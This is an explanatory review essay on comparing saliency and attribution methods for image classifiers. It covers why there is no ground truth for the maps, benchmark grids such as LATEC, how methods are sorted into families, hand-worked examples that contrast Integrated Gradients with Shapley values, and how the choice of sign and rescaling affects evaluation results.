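# Comparing saliency and attribution methods across datasets and models

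## What is being compared and why there is no answer key

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the model's output. When the input is an image, the numbers form a saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap over the original. Jaheen notes in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) that developers of mammography classifiers routinely show these maps next to the classifier's prediction, and that readers take a map that highlights the lesion as evidence that the prediction is based on the cancer. The many attribution methods often produce conflicting maps for the same prediction. To compare the methods, researchers run several on the same models and images, score the quality of the maps with formulas called metrics, and rank the methods. They need metrics because nobody has a correct map to compare the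 others with.

### Two maps of one prediction

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a bird on a branch "bird". The classifier is a function that takes the pixel values and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The gradient of the "bird" score with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes, one per pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose by a tiny amount. Many attribution methods start from this gradient.

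Suppose one method marks the bird's head and another marks the branch. If the model learned to recognise branches, the map of the branch is the accurate one, even though most people would trust the map of the head. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses a similar bird example to describe four possibilities. A sensible-looking map may come from a sound model and a faithful method, or from a flawed model and a method that misrepresents it. An odd-looking map may come from a flawed model and a faithful method, or from a sound model and a method that misrepresents it. In either case, the map alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

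Disagreement on this scale is common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied several methods to one pretrained image classifier, ResNet-18, and measured how similarly they ordered the pixels of each image, using rank correlation, which runs from -1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The correlation was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from an "empty" reference input to the image, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. It was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the image instead of pixels, so the extent of disagreement depends partly on the size of the parts being ranked. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners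 either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two attribution maps of the same model can rank the inputs differently and both be correct, as a model with two inputs shows. Let the output be 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, so that the output is 7. The gradient is (2, 1), which ranks a first because a small change in a moves the output twice as much as the same change in b. Multiplying each slope by its input gives (2, 5), which ranks b first because b supplies 5 of the 7. We know this model completely, so the rankings differ only because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, makes the general point that a plain gradient map and a KernelSHAP map measure different quantities, so agreement between them would be surprising. But if a method gives different orderings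 on repeated runs with identical settings, the method itself is unstable.

This is also the main reason there is no answer key. Anyone with access to a neural network can read all its weights, but researchers have not agreed on how to reduce millions of operations to one number per pixel, so "what the model used" is not yet a single quantity that they could look up.

Human expectation is a poor substitute for an answer key. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a classifier. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output, which is a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks right. The paper then replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The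 maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, did not change, so they could hardly have reflected what the network had learned. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the rank correlation with the original map, computed with positive and negative contributions distinguished, fell to zero almost at once. Several groups have since found confounding factors in this randomization test, so its list of passes and failures is not final.

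In medical images, a radiologist's outline of the lesion is closer to an answer key, but it records where the disease is, and a classifier may have used something else. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared saliency maps for a breast MRI classifier. Most of the methods that explain a particular class marked the lesion in malignant cases. They then removed patches of the scans in each method's order of importance and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell, using the area under the confidence curve (lower is better). Two methods reached 0.336, the rest of that group lay between 0.41 and 0.45, and a random order gave 0.512. Maps that a clinician would find about equally convincing therefore differed a good deal in how well they identified what affected the prediction. Conversely, the two leading methods scored almost the same but produced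 visibly different maps for scans without a lesion.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about saliency maps can easily mix up three questions: whether the model is accurate, whether the explanation accurately describes the model, and whether the metric that scores the explanation is reliable.

Only accuracy has an answer key in the ordinary sense. Researchers run the classifier on labelled images they have held back and count how many it gets right. The breast MRI classifier did only moderately well, with 57% of its three-way labels correct. Poolpol and colleagues argue that it can still serve as a test bed, because an explanation should reflect the learned model whether or not that model is any good, so a faithful map of a bad classifier will show bad reasons. That seems right by definition, though they leave open whether the same methods would perform best with a stronger model.

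Whether an explanation is true of the model is the question of faithfulness: how well a map reflects what the model used, as distinct from what a person would look at. The related measure of localization, how far a map falls on the labelled object, is easier to compute and easier to misread. Jaheen's mammography study shows how much can hide inside a localization score. In maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method that produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, the peak hit 58% of cancers in non-dense breasts and only 44% in dense ones. That gap could come from the image, from the classifier or from the attribution method, and Jaheen ran a control for each part:

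- A simple filter that marks small spots standing out from their surroundings, without any classifier, also did worse in dense breasts. On a score that compares the saliency on the lesion with the saliency on the rest of the breast, its gap was 0.44 bits against 0.86 for Grad-CAM, so part of the trouble was that the lesions were harder to see.
- Grad-CAM maps from networks with random weights showed no gap between the two groups. The gap therefore needed something that the classifiers had learned.
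- When Jaheen painted over the lesion with surrounding tissue, the malignancy score fell by less in dense breasts, relative to painting over other regions. The classifiers were relying less on the lesion there.

The last control matters most for the comparison of methods. If a classifier relies less on the lesion, a faithful map ought to mark the lesion less, and a metric that deducts points for this gives a lower score to a correct map. It is hard to say how much of the gap arises this way, because differences in lesion type account for about half or more of it, depending on the method and the score, and all the images come from one collection of digitized film.

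*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) describes evaluation as a chain of three functions: a model turns an image into a prediction, an attribution method turns the image and the model into a map, and a metric turns the map into a score. The prediction can be checked against a label, but there is no label for the map, and therefore none for the score computed from it. Synthetic datasets, in which researchers plant the relevant features themselves, only partly solve this problem, because the model may have learned to use other features.

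Hedström and colleagues used metrics that all aim to measure faithfulness to score three attribution methods on a small network that classified handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. The plain gradient ranked first under one metric and last under another. Without an answer key, nobody can directly establish which metric measures faithfulness (its validity), but researchers can test whether a metric behaves consistently when the conditions barely change (its reliability). There are many metrics to test, as Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with relevant metrics and sorted them into 41 groups.

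Hedström and colleagues call this third level of inquiry meta-evaluation, "the process of evaluating the evaluation method". The term also covers comparing rankings across settings, where a setting is one combination of dataset, model and metric in which researchers rank all the methods. A metric might work well on one classifier and still produce a ranking that doesn't hold on the next, so researchers need to check the ranking as well as the metric.

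### The grid

Quantitative comparisons all fill in the same kind of grid, with five axes: method, dataset, model, metric and image. Each cell holds the score, under one metric, of one method's map for one model's classification of one image from one dataset. Summarising over the images gives each method a single score for each combination of dataset, model and metric, and sorting the methods by that score gives a ranking.

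The model axis usually includes two kinds of architecture, or backbone. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image and builds up larger patterns layer by layer. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. Some attribution methods read internal quantities that only one kind of backbone has. For example, methods that need attention weights can't be run on a CNN, so its column in the grid has gaps.

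*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the best example of a large grid. This benchmark covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, 6 for robustness (how little a map changes when the input changes slightly) and 3 for complexity (how spread out a map is). The inputs are flat images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Each input type has three datasets and three models. For images and volumes, two of the models are CNNs and one is a transformer. The published total is 7,560 combinations of method, dataset, model and metric, fewer than a full grid would give, because three of the methods need a transformer and another three do not work on point clouds.

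| Input type | Method–model pairs | Datasets | Metrics | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 | 3 | 20 | 2,700 |
| Volumes | 14 + 14 + 17 = 45 | 3 | 20 | 2,700 |
| Point clouds | 11 + 11 + 14 = 36 | 3 | 20 | 2,160 |
| Total | | | | 7,560 |

Klein and colleagues computed 326,790 saliency maps from up to 1,000 inputs per dataset, then drew 50 inputs per dataset for scoring. They released 378,000 scores, 50 for each of 7,560 combinations, but scored only 18,900 of the maps, about 6%. Scoring a subset is sensible because some metrics call the model many times for each map, but the total of 378,000 scores can make the evidence for any one ranking seem stronger than it is, since each ranking rests on only 50 inputs.

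*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) divides a similar amount of evaluation differently, testing 13 methods on 8 backbones with 5 metrics, all on a single set of 1,000 images. It uses twenty times as many images per cell as LATEC and a much wider choice of backbones, but only one dataset. Its results can therefore show whether a ranking carries over from a CNN to a recent transformer, but not whether it carries over from everyday photographs to retina scans, which LATEC can at least begin to address.

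### Eighteen earlier studies

The case for grids of this size is that earlier comparisons covered too few methods and metrics. Klein and colleagues tabulate 18 studies from 2018 to 2023 that compared attribution methods on images. The median study covered five distinct methods and two metrics. None used more than four distinct metrics, and two used no metrics and judged the maps by eye. The choice of methods was also patchy. None of the 18 included Expected Gradients, which did best in LATEC on faithfulness and robustness taken together.

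With samples this small, the studies reach conflicting conclusions. Klein and colleagues give the example of Grad-CAM, whose assessment changes with the evaluation setup. It passed the 2018 randomization tests, which are among the 18 studies. Newer results are also mixed. In 2026, Grad-CAM was one of the two strongest methods for the breast MRI classifier. In the same year, Nishankar and colleagues compared how well methods place their peak on the object. Grad-CAM ranked first or joint first for ResNet-50 (a CNN) and ViT-B/16 (a standard vision transformer), but last for EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation.

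Some of this conflict is only apparent. Sensitivity to the weights, effect on the prediction and overlap with the object are different properties, and a method can have one without the others. Each verdict in the table of 18 studies is also relative to the pool of methods that study compared, so a method can do well against two weak methods and poorly against ten strong ones without contradiction. But a practitioner deciding whether to use Grad-CAM cannot tell from the verdicts alone how much of the conflict comes from the metric, the backbone, the dataset or the pool. Finding out requires varying each one while holding the others fixed.

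Researchers first choose the methods and sort them into families, treating each family as one kind of method. They then put the maps into a comparable form and score them. Next they check the metrics, turn the scores into a ranking, and repeat the ranking on other datasets and models. How they sort the methods into families can change the final result.

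## Choosing the methods and sorting them into families

A benchmark ranks only the methods its researchers chose to run, and those choices vary considerably. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into gradient methods, perturbation methods (which change the image and record how the output responds) and class activation map (CAM) methods, such as Grad-CAM. But seven of the eight methods it ranks pass a signal backward through the network, the eighth reuses the output of one of those seven, and none is a perturbation method. The top-ranked method has therefore beaten only methods that work in much the same way. Nishankar and colleagues include three perturbation methods among their 13. Klein and colleagues' 17 methods also include three approximations to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint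 payoff.

Some of these choices follow from the models. Nishankar and colleagues ran attention rollout on only one of their eight backbones because it needs a transformer's attention weights in a particular form. Duan and colleagues left out transformers because most of the methods they compared were designed for CNNs. Other choices are judgements, as when Klein and colleagues dropped two noise-averaging methods, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, after a trial in which they brought no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness.

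### Methods that start from the gradient

Let x be the list of input values, xᵢ one of them, and f(x) the model's score for the class that the map explains. The plain gradient gives input i the slope

Gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

and many implementations then drop the sign. It costs one backward pass through the network. Its main weakness is saturation, for which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Raising the input from 0 to 1 lifts the output from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is almost flat by then, with a slope of 0.034. The plain gradient therefore marks the only input as nearly irrelevant.

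Input × Gradient multiplies each slope by its input:

IxGᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

For a linear model this is the exact contribution of the input. It doesn't cure saturation, and in the example it also gives 0.034.

SmoothGrad averages the slopes over N noisy copies of the image:

SGᵢ = (1/N) × Σₙ ∂f(x + εₙ)/∂xᵢ

Here εₙ is the random noise added to copy n. As N grows, the average approaches the gradient of the model's output averaged over the noise, so SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the model. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs. Nishankar and colleagues' formula keeps them, but the one in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes absolute values before averaging, so two benchmarks can use the same name for different computations. VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean.

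Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes along a straight path from a reference input r to the image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

The number t runs from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the image). Software approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps, each with its own backward pass. The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. This holds because the output changes at each point on the path at a rate equal to the sum of each pixel's slope times its (xᵢ − rᵢ), and adding up those changes gives the whole difference. In the saturated example, the integral is 0.993, which is the full rise. However, the result depends on r. With a black reference image, xᵢ − rᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels score zero even if the model relies on them.

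Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward, but divides up the score itself. Each unit j in the network has a relevance Rⱼ, which it passes to the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight connecting it to unit j, and k runs over all the units that feed j. A common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. DeepLIFT is similar but divides up the difference between each unit's activity on the image and on a reference input.

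### Heatmaps from inside the network

A late layer of a CNN holds many feature maps, each a small grid recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM adds these grids together, weighting each by its average effect on the class score:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(p))

Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, Z is the number of positions, αₖ is the weight of map k and L(p) is the heatmap's value at p. Software then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image. Several of Nishankar and colleagues' backbones end in a 7 × 7 grid for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and the heatmap can't show finer detail.

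Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive slopes, so that several small objects of the same class can all count:

wₖ = Σₚ cₖ(p) × max(0, ∂f/∂Aₖ(p))

cₖ(p) = D₂ / (2D₂ + Tₖ × D₃)

D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to Aₖ(p), and Tₖ is the sum of feature map k over all positions. The new weight wₖ replaces αₖ. Score-CAM also uses a weighted sum of feature maps, but without gradients. It enlarges each feature map to make a soft mask, multiplies the image by it, and derives the weight from the class score of the masked image.

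Attention rollout reads a vision transformer's attention weights. In layer l, the matrix Bₗ records how much each patch draws on every other patch, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units. Rollout multiplies the layers together:

Rₗ = ½ (Bₗ + I) × Rₗ₋₁, starting from R₀ = I

The identity matrix I stands for the connections that carry each patch past the attention step unchanged. The map is the final matrix's row for the classification token, an extra element that gathers information for the label. The formula doesn't include the class score f, so rollout gives the same map whether the class is "bird" or "branch".

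### Methods that hide parts of the image

These methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion covers one patch P at a time with a fill value, such as black or grey, and records the drop in the score:

Occ(P) = f(x) − f(x with P covered)

RISE hides many random parts at once. Let mₙ(i) be 1 if mask n leaves pixel i visible and 0 if it hides it, let q be the probability that a pixel stays visible, and let N be the number of masks, usually thousands. Then

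RISEᵢ = (1/(N × q)) × Σₙ f(x under mask n) × mₙ(i)

which is roughly the average class score over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

LIME first cuts the image into segments. A mask z is now a list of ones and zeros, one per segment, and LIME looks for a simple additive formula g(z) = c₀ + Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ that imitates the model on many masked images. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × [f(x under mask z) − g(z)]² + penalty

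where π(z) gives more weight to masks that leave more of the image intact, and the penalty keeps the formula short. The coefficient cᵢ is the score of segment i. Occlusion, RISE and LIME all show the model images unlike those it learned from, and all depend on the fill value.

### Shapley values and three approximations

Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in a set S are present. Add the d inputs one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when input i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

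φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set, which means 1,048,576 masked images for twenty segments.

The Shapley formula doesn't specify how to replace absent inputs, so a pixel's Shapley value is incomplete unless the replacement method is stated. One can replace absent inputs with a fixed reference, with values drawn from the data regardless of the visible inputs, or with values that are plausible given the visible inputs. The last two methods give the same Shapley values only when the inputs are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not.

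Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression without the penalty and with a particular choice of weights:

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)]

|z| is the number of visible segments and C(d, |z|) counts the ways of choosing them. The weight is infinite when all or none are visible, so the software makes the formula match the model exactly in those two cases. Fitted to all possible masks, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values. In practice Kernel SHAP fits a sample of the masks, so its scores vary from run to run.

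DeepLIFT SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs. The approximation can be inexact even for a single ReLU unit, which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, and one fixed reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* nevertheless describes it as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference. For example, suppose a unit outputs max(0, 2a + b − 1), with a = b = 1 and a reference of zero for both. The value inside the unit rises by 3, from −1 to 2, but the output rises by only 2. DeepLIFT therefore scales the contributions of 2 and 1 by two thirds and returns (4/3, 2/3), while the Shapley values are (3/2, 1/2).

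Expected Gradients, which many software libraries and papers call GradientSHAP, averages Integrated Gradients over references:

EGᵢ = average over r and t of (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ

It draws r from the training images and t uniformly between 0 and 1. How close the result comes to a Shapley value depends on how the inputs interact.

### One function worked by hand

A function such as 2a + b has no interaction, since each input adds its own amount. Take instead

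f(a, b) = a + ab²

at a = 1 and b = 2, where the output is 5, with (0, 0) as the reference. The input a adds 1 by itself. The remaining 4 comes from ab², which needs both inputs.

- **Plain gradient.** The slope for a is 1 + b² = 5 and the slope for b is 2ab = 4.
- **Input × Gradient.** Multiplying by the inputs gives 1 × 5 = 5 and 2 × 4 = 8.
- **Integrated Gradients.** On the straight path the inputs are t and 2t. The slope for a is 1 + 4t², which averages 7/3, and multiplying by a = 1 leaves 7/3. The slope for b is 4t², which averages 4/3, and multiplying by b = 2 gives 8/3.
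- **Shapley value.** If a arrives first, it adds 1 and b then adds 4. If b arrives first, it adds nothing and a then adds 5. The averages are 3 for a and 2 for b.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5 | 4 | 9 | a |
| Input × Gradient | 5 | 8 | 13 | b |
| Integrated Gradients | 7/3 | 8/3 | 5 | b |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 5 | a |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both divide the full output of 5 among the inputs, but they rank the inputs differently, and a better approximation would not remove this difference. The Shapley value splits the interaction of 4 equally because neither input produces any of it alone. Integrated Gradients gives b twice as large a share of the interaction as the other input because b is squared and so accounts for twice as much of the growth along the path.

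Changing the reference can remove the difference between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. With (1, 0) as the reference, only b differs from the image, so both methods return (0, 4). If the two references are equally likely, Expected Gradients averages the Integrated Gradients scores to (7/6, 10/3), while the averaged Shapley values are (3/2, 3). The gap is small here, but drawing more references in the same proportions would not close it, so GradientSHAP is not simply a noisy estimate of the Shapley value.

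### Ways to sort the methods

*Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods by the type of data and the type of explanation returned, such as a saliency map, a rule or a set of typical examples. This helps a user pick a tool, but it puts every method in an image benchmark into one group. The survey also lists the common distinction between model-agnostic methods, which work on any model, and model-specific ones. This is close to sorting methods by the access they need, whether to outputs only, gradients, or the activity of a particular layer.

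Another way to sort methods is by how they compute their scores, which is probably how most families got their names. A third is by the size of the parts they score.

| Method | Access needed | Main step | Unit scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Averages slopes along a path | Pixel |
| Expected Gradients | Gradients | Averages slopes over paths and references | Pixel |
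| Grad-CAM | Gradients and a layer's activity | Weights feature maps | Grid cell |
| Score-CAM | Outputs and a layer's activity | Weights feature maps | Grid cell |
| LIME | Outputs | Fits a formula to masked images | Segment |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | Fits a formula to masked images | Segment |
| Occlusion | Outputs | Covers patches one at a time | Patch |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | Multiplies matrices | Image patch |

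Methods can also be grouped by the axioms they satisfy, which are properties that follow from a method's formula and hold on any dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* tabulates nine axioms, and the selection below covers four of them. The first is completeness. The second requires a score of zero for any input that the model ignores. The third, implementation invariance, requires identical maps for two networks that compute the same function. The fourth, consistency, requires that an input's score not fall when the model changes, provided the input contributes at least as much as before alongside every set of other inputs.

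| Method | Completeness | Ignored input scores zero | Implementation invariance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input × Gradient | Conditional | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GradientSHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditional |
| Exact Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
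| Kernel SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditional |
| LIME | Conditional | Conditional | Yes | No |
| Occlusion | No | Conditional | Yes | No |
| RISE | No | Conditional | Yes | No |
| LRP | Yes | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |

"Conditional" covers cases that depend on the architecture, the propagation rule or the amount of sampling. For example, Grad-CAM's entry for implementation invariance is conditional because the method uses an internal layer, and two networks with different internal layers can produce identical outputs.

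The table's entries need checking before anyone uses them to build families. "Conditional" looks generous for RISE in the column on ignored inputs. If the worked function had a third input that the model ignores, and RISE hid each input half the time, that input would score 1.5, the average output over all masks, when it should score zero. More tellingly, the paper gives Expected Gradients and GradientSHAP the same formula but puts the first among path methods and the second among Shapley methods. Their entries also differ for consistency and for continuity (whether the scores change smoothly with the input). Since the formulas are the same, these differences must come from how the table was compiled.

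These bases group the methods differently. LIME and Kernel SHAP need the same access, follow the same steps and score the same segments, but they satisfy different axioms. Kernel SHAP and GradientSHAP satisfy almost the same axioms but share nothing else in the tables. Score-CAM shares its main step with Grad-CAM and produces a similarly coarse map, but sorting methods by whether they use gradients would separate them. Researchers can also group methods by how similar their maps or scores are in practice, without comparing their formulas. Those groups depend on the models, images and metrics used.

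### One method in several families

It is not surprising, then, that published family assignments conflict.

| Method | Nishankar and colleagues | Klein and colleagues | *Local Additive Feature Attribution* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients / GradientSHAP | Gradient | SHAP | Path and Shapley |
| Kernel SHAP | Not tested | SHAP and linear surrogate | Shapley |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | No subgroup named | Path |
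| Grad-CAM | CAM | CAM | Gradient and backpropagation |
| LRP adapted to transformers | Attention | Attention | Gradient and backpropagation |

The classification of GradientSHAP matters most because two benchmarks that report results by family put it in different families. Nishankar and colleagues, in August 2026, count it as one of six gradient methods, which fits how it is computed. Klein and colleagues count it as one of three SHAP methods, which fits its name and its use of many reference inputs. The two benchmarks' results for "gradient methods" therefore cover different sets of methods.

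Klein and colleagues also place Kernel SHAP in two groups. They group it with LIME as a linear surrogate, meaning a method that imitates the model with a simple additive formula, and with Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP as a SHAP method. Both groupings are accurate, but any summary that compares family averages has to count Kernel SHAP twice or assign it to one family.

Guided Grad-CAM, the eighth method in Duan and colleagues' ranking, is a hybrid. It multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap, pixel by pixel, by a map from Guided Backpropagation, the gradient variant that failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test. The heatmap selects the region, and the Guided Backpropagation map supplies the fine detail within it. Duan and colleagues also rank Guided Backpropagation separately, so their ranking compares Guided Grad-CAM with one of its own components.

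### Theories that cover many methods

The conflicts would matter less if one theory put every method in its place. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, come closest for methods that divide up an output. They expand the model around a reference input r as a Taylor series, a sum of powers and products of the inputs. They then sort the terms by the inputs that appear in them:

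f(x) = f(r) + Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

The independent effect ψ(i) collects all terms that contain only input i. The interaction effect J(S) collects all terms that contain exactly the inputs in the set S. In the worked function, ψ(a) is 1, ψ(b) is 0 and J(a, b) is 4. Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, which can be computed from the function's outputs with and without each input, so no derivatives are needed: f(1, 2) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 2) + f(0, 0) = 5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 4.

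Each of the fourteen methods then becomes a rule for handing out these effects:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × ψ(j) + Σ_S wᵢₛ × J(S)

The methods differ only in the weights w. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its |S| participants. Integrated Gradients divides each term in proportion to the exponents, so a and b received one third and two thirds of 4. Expected Gradients uses the same exponent rule and averages over references, so it differed from the Shapley value in the worked function. Occlusion gives every participant the whole interaction. Its scores, (5, 4), sum to 9 because it counts the interaction of 4 twice.

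Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair rule. An independent effect should go entirely to its own input, an interaction should go only to its participants, and the shares should add up to the whole interaction. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and a standard version of DeepLIFT satisfy all three. The principles are a useful filter because they exclude Occlusion, but they don't determine a unique map, since Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value rank a and b in opposite orders. The derivation also needs a smooth function, so for ReLU networks, which have kinks, Deng and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

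Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 methods that mask inputs. They classify each method by how it removes inputs, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP all measure the prediction, so they differ only in how they remove inputs and summarise the results.

The worked function shows how much the summary alone matters. Removing inputs by setting them to zero gives four outputs: 0 with neither input, 1 with only a, 0 with only b, and 5 with both. Every method below uses these same four numbers.

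| Method | Summary | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop when one input goes | 5 | 4 |
| RISE, each input visible half the time | Average output when present | 3 | 2.5 |
| LIME, equal weights and no penalty | Best-fitting additive formula | 3 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, all masks | Shapley value | 3 | 2 |

LIME matches the Shapley value here only because there are two inputs and the masks are weighted equally. As the weight on the mask that hides everything shrinks, LIME's scores move towards Occlusion's (5, 4).

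Because the three choices are independent, researchers can combine them freely, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. They also criticise the usual families (perturbation, gradient, propagation) because, in their view, the methods within them "seldom share a precise mechanism". However, their own scheme covers only methods that remove inputs. This excludes Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, so the scheme can't organise a whole benchmark.

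*Local Additive Feature Attribution* is broader and looser. It describes each method by up to five choices: what absence means, the reference, the path, the distribution of masks, and the quantity that a backward rule preserves. It concludes that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This is sound advice for designing a comparison, but a benchmark with 17 methods can't hold all five choices fixed, because most of the methods have only some of them.

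### What a shared formula implies

Some attribution methods are mathematically equivalent on certain networks. On a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside each unit), LRP-ε applied to every layer gives the same map as Input × Gradient, so a ranking that includes both would count one method twice. The equivalence no longer holds if the network has biases or if LRP uses different rules in different layers.

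Most of the unifying results are weaker, because they fit different methods into one template. Deng and colleagues give Input × Gradient and Grad-CAM the same entry in their table, a single first-order effect, because they treat each method as explaining a linear approximation of the network. The variables in that approximation are pixels for Input × Gradient and cells of late-layer feature maps for Grad-CAM, so the two methods produce visibly different maps.

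Methods with nearly identical formulas can score very differently. Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients differ only in their references, yet on images all three of Klein and colleagues' complexity metrics rank Integrated Gradients third of 17 and Expected Gradients last. Integrated Gradients therefore produces some of the most concentrated maps in the benchmark, and Expected Gradients the most spread out. Scores also vary among the SHAP methods. Across the faithfulness metrics on images, DeepLIFT SHAP has an average rank of 4.8, Expected Gradients 5.9, Kernel SHAP 14.3 and LIME 14.7. Kernel SHAP thus ranks close to LIME, whose segments and regression it shares, and far from the other two SHAP methods. The segments are chosen before the Shapley formula is applied, and Klein and colleagues report that both LIME and Kernel SHAP depend strongly on how well the segments suit the image.

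## Making the maps comparable before scoring them

Researchers choose the segments that LIME and Kernel SHAP score, along with many other settings, before they compute any metric. Raw maps from different methods are in different units. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a number that can be positive or negative, Grad-CAM gives a coarse grid of non-negative numbers, and attention rollout gives weights that don't depend on the class. The two largest recent benchmarks convert these maps to a common form in different ways.

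| Choice | Klein and colleagues (LATEC) | Nishankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Class explained | Predicted class | Predicted class |
| Sign | Positive values only | Absolute values |
| Rescaling | Per image | Per image, to the range 0 to 1 |
| CAM layer for images | Last block | Standard late layer of each backbone |
| Segments for LIME | Square cells, 16 × 16 pixels | Superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) |
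| Activation functions | Some replaced with ReLU in CNNs before training | Unchanged |
| Tuning | By eye, on five inputs per dataset | No search over CAM layers |

### Class and sign

Explaining the predicted class is the natural choice for showing why the model gave its answer. Explaining the labelled class instead changes the map whenever the model is wrong. For the breast MRI classifier with 57% accuracy, the two rules would pick different classes for 43% of the scans.

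A study also has to choose between the class score and the class probability. Softmax computes the probabilities from the scores and makes them sum to 1 across all classes. Suppose there are only two classes, "bird" and "aeroplane", and a pixel adds 2 to both scores. The pixel contributes 2 to the bird score but nothing to the bird probability, because with two classes the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the score before softmax.

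The sign rule has a larger effect than one might expect, which we can illustrate by applying each benchmark's rule to a signed map of four pixels.

| Pixel | Signed score | Positive only, rescaled | Absolute, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Order | A, C, D, B | A, C, then B and D tied | B, A, C, D |

The last two columns come from the same map, but their rank correlation is only about 0.1. A metric that removes the most important pixel first would remove A under LATEC's rule and B under the absolute-value rule. If the signed scores are right, removing A lowers the class score and removing B raises it, so a test that rewards a falling score would penalise the absolute map from the first step.

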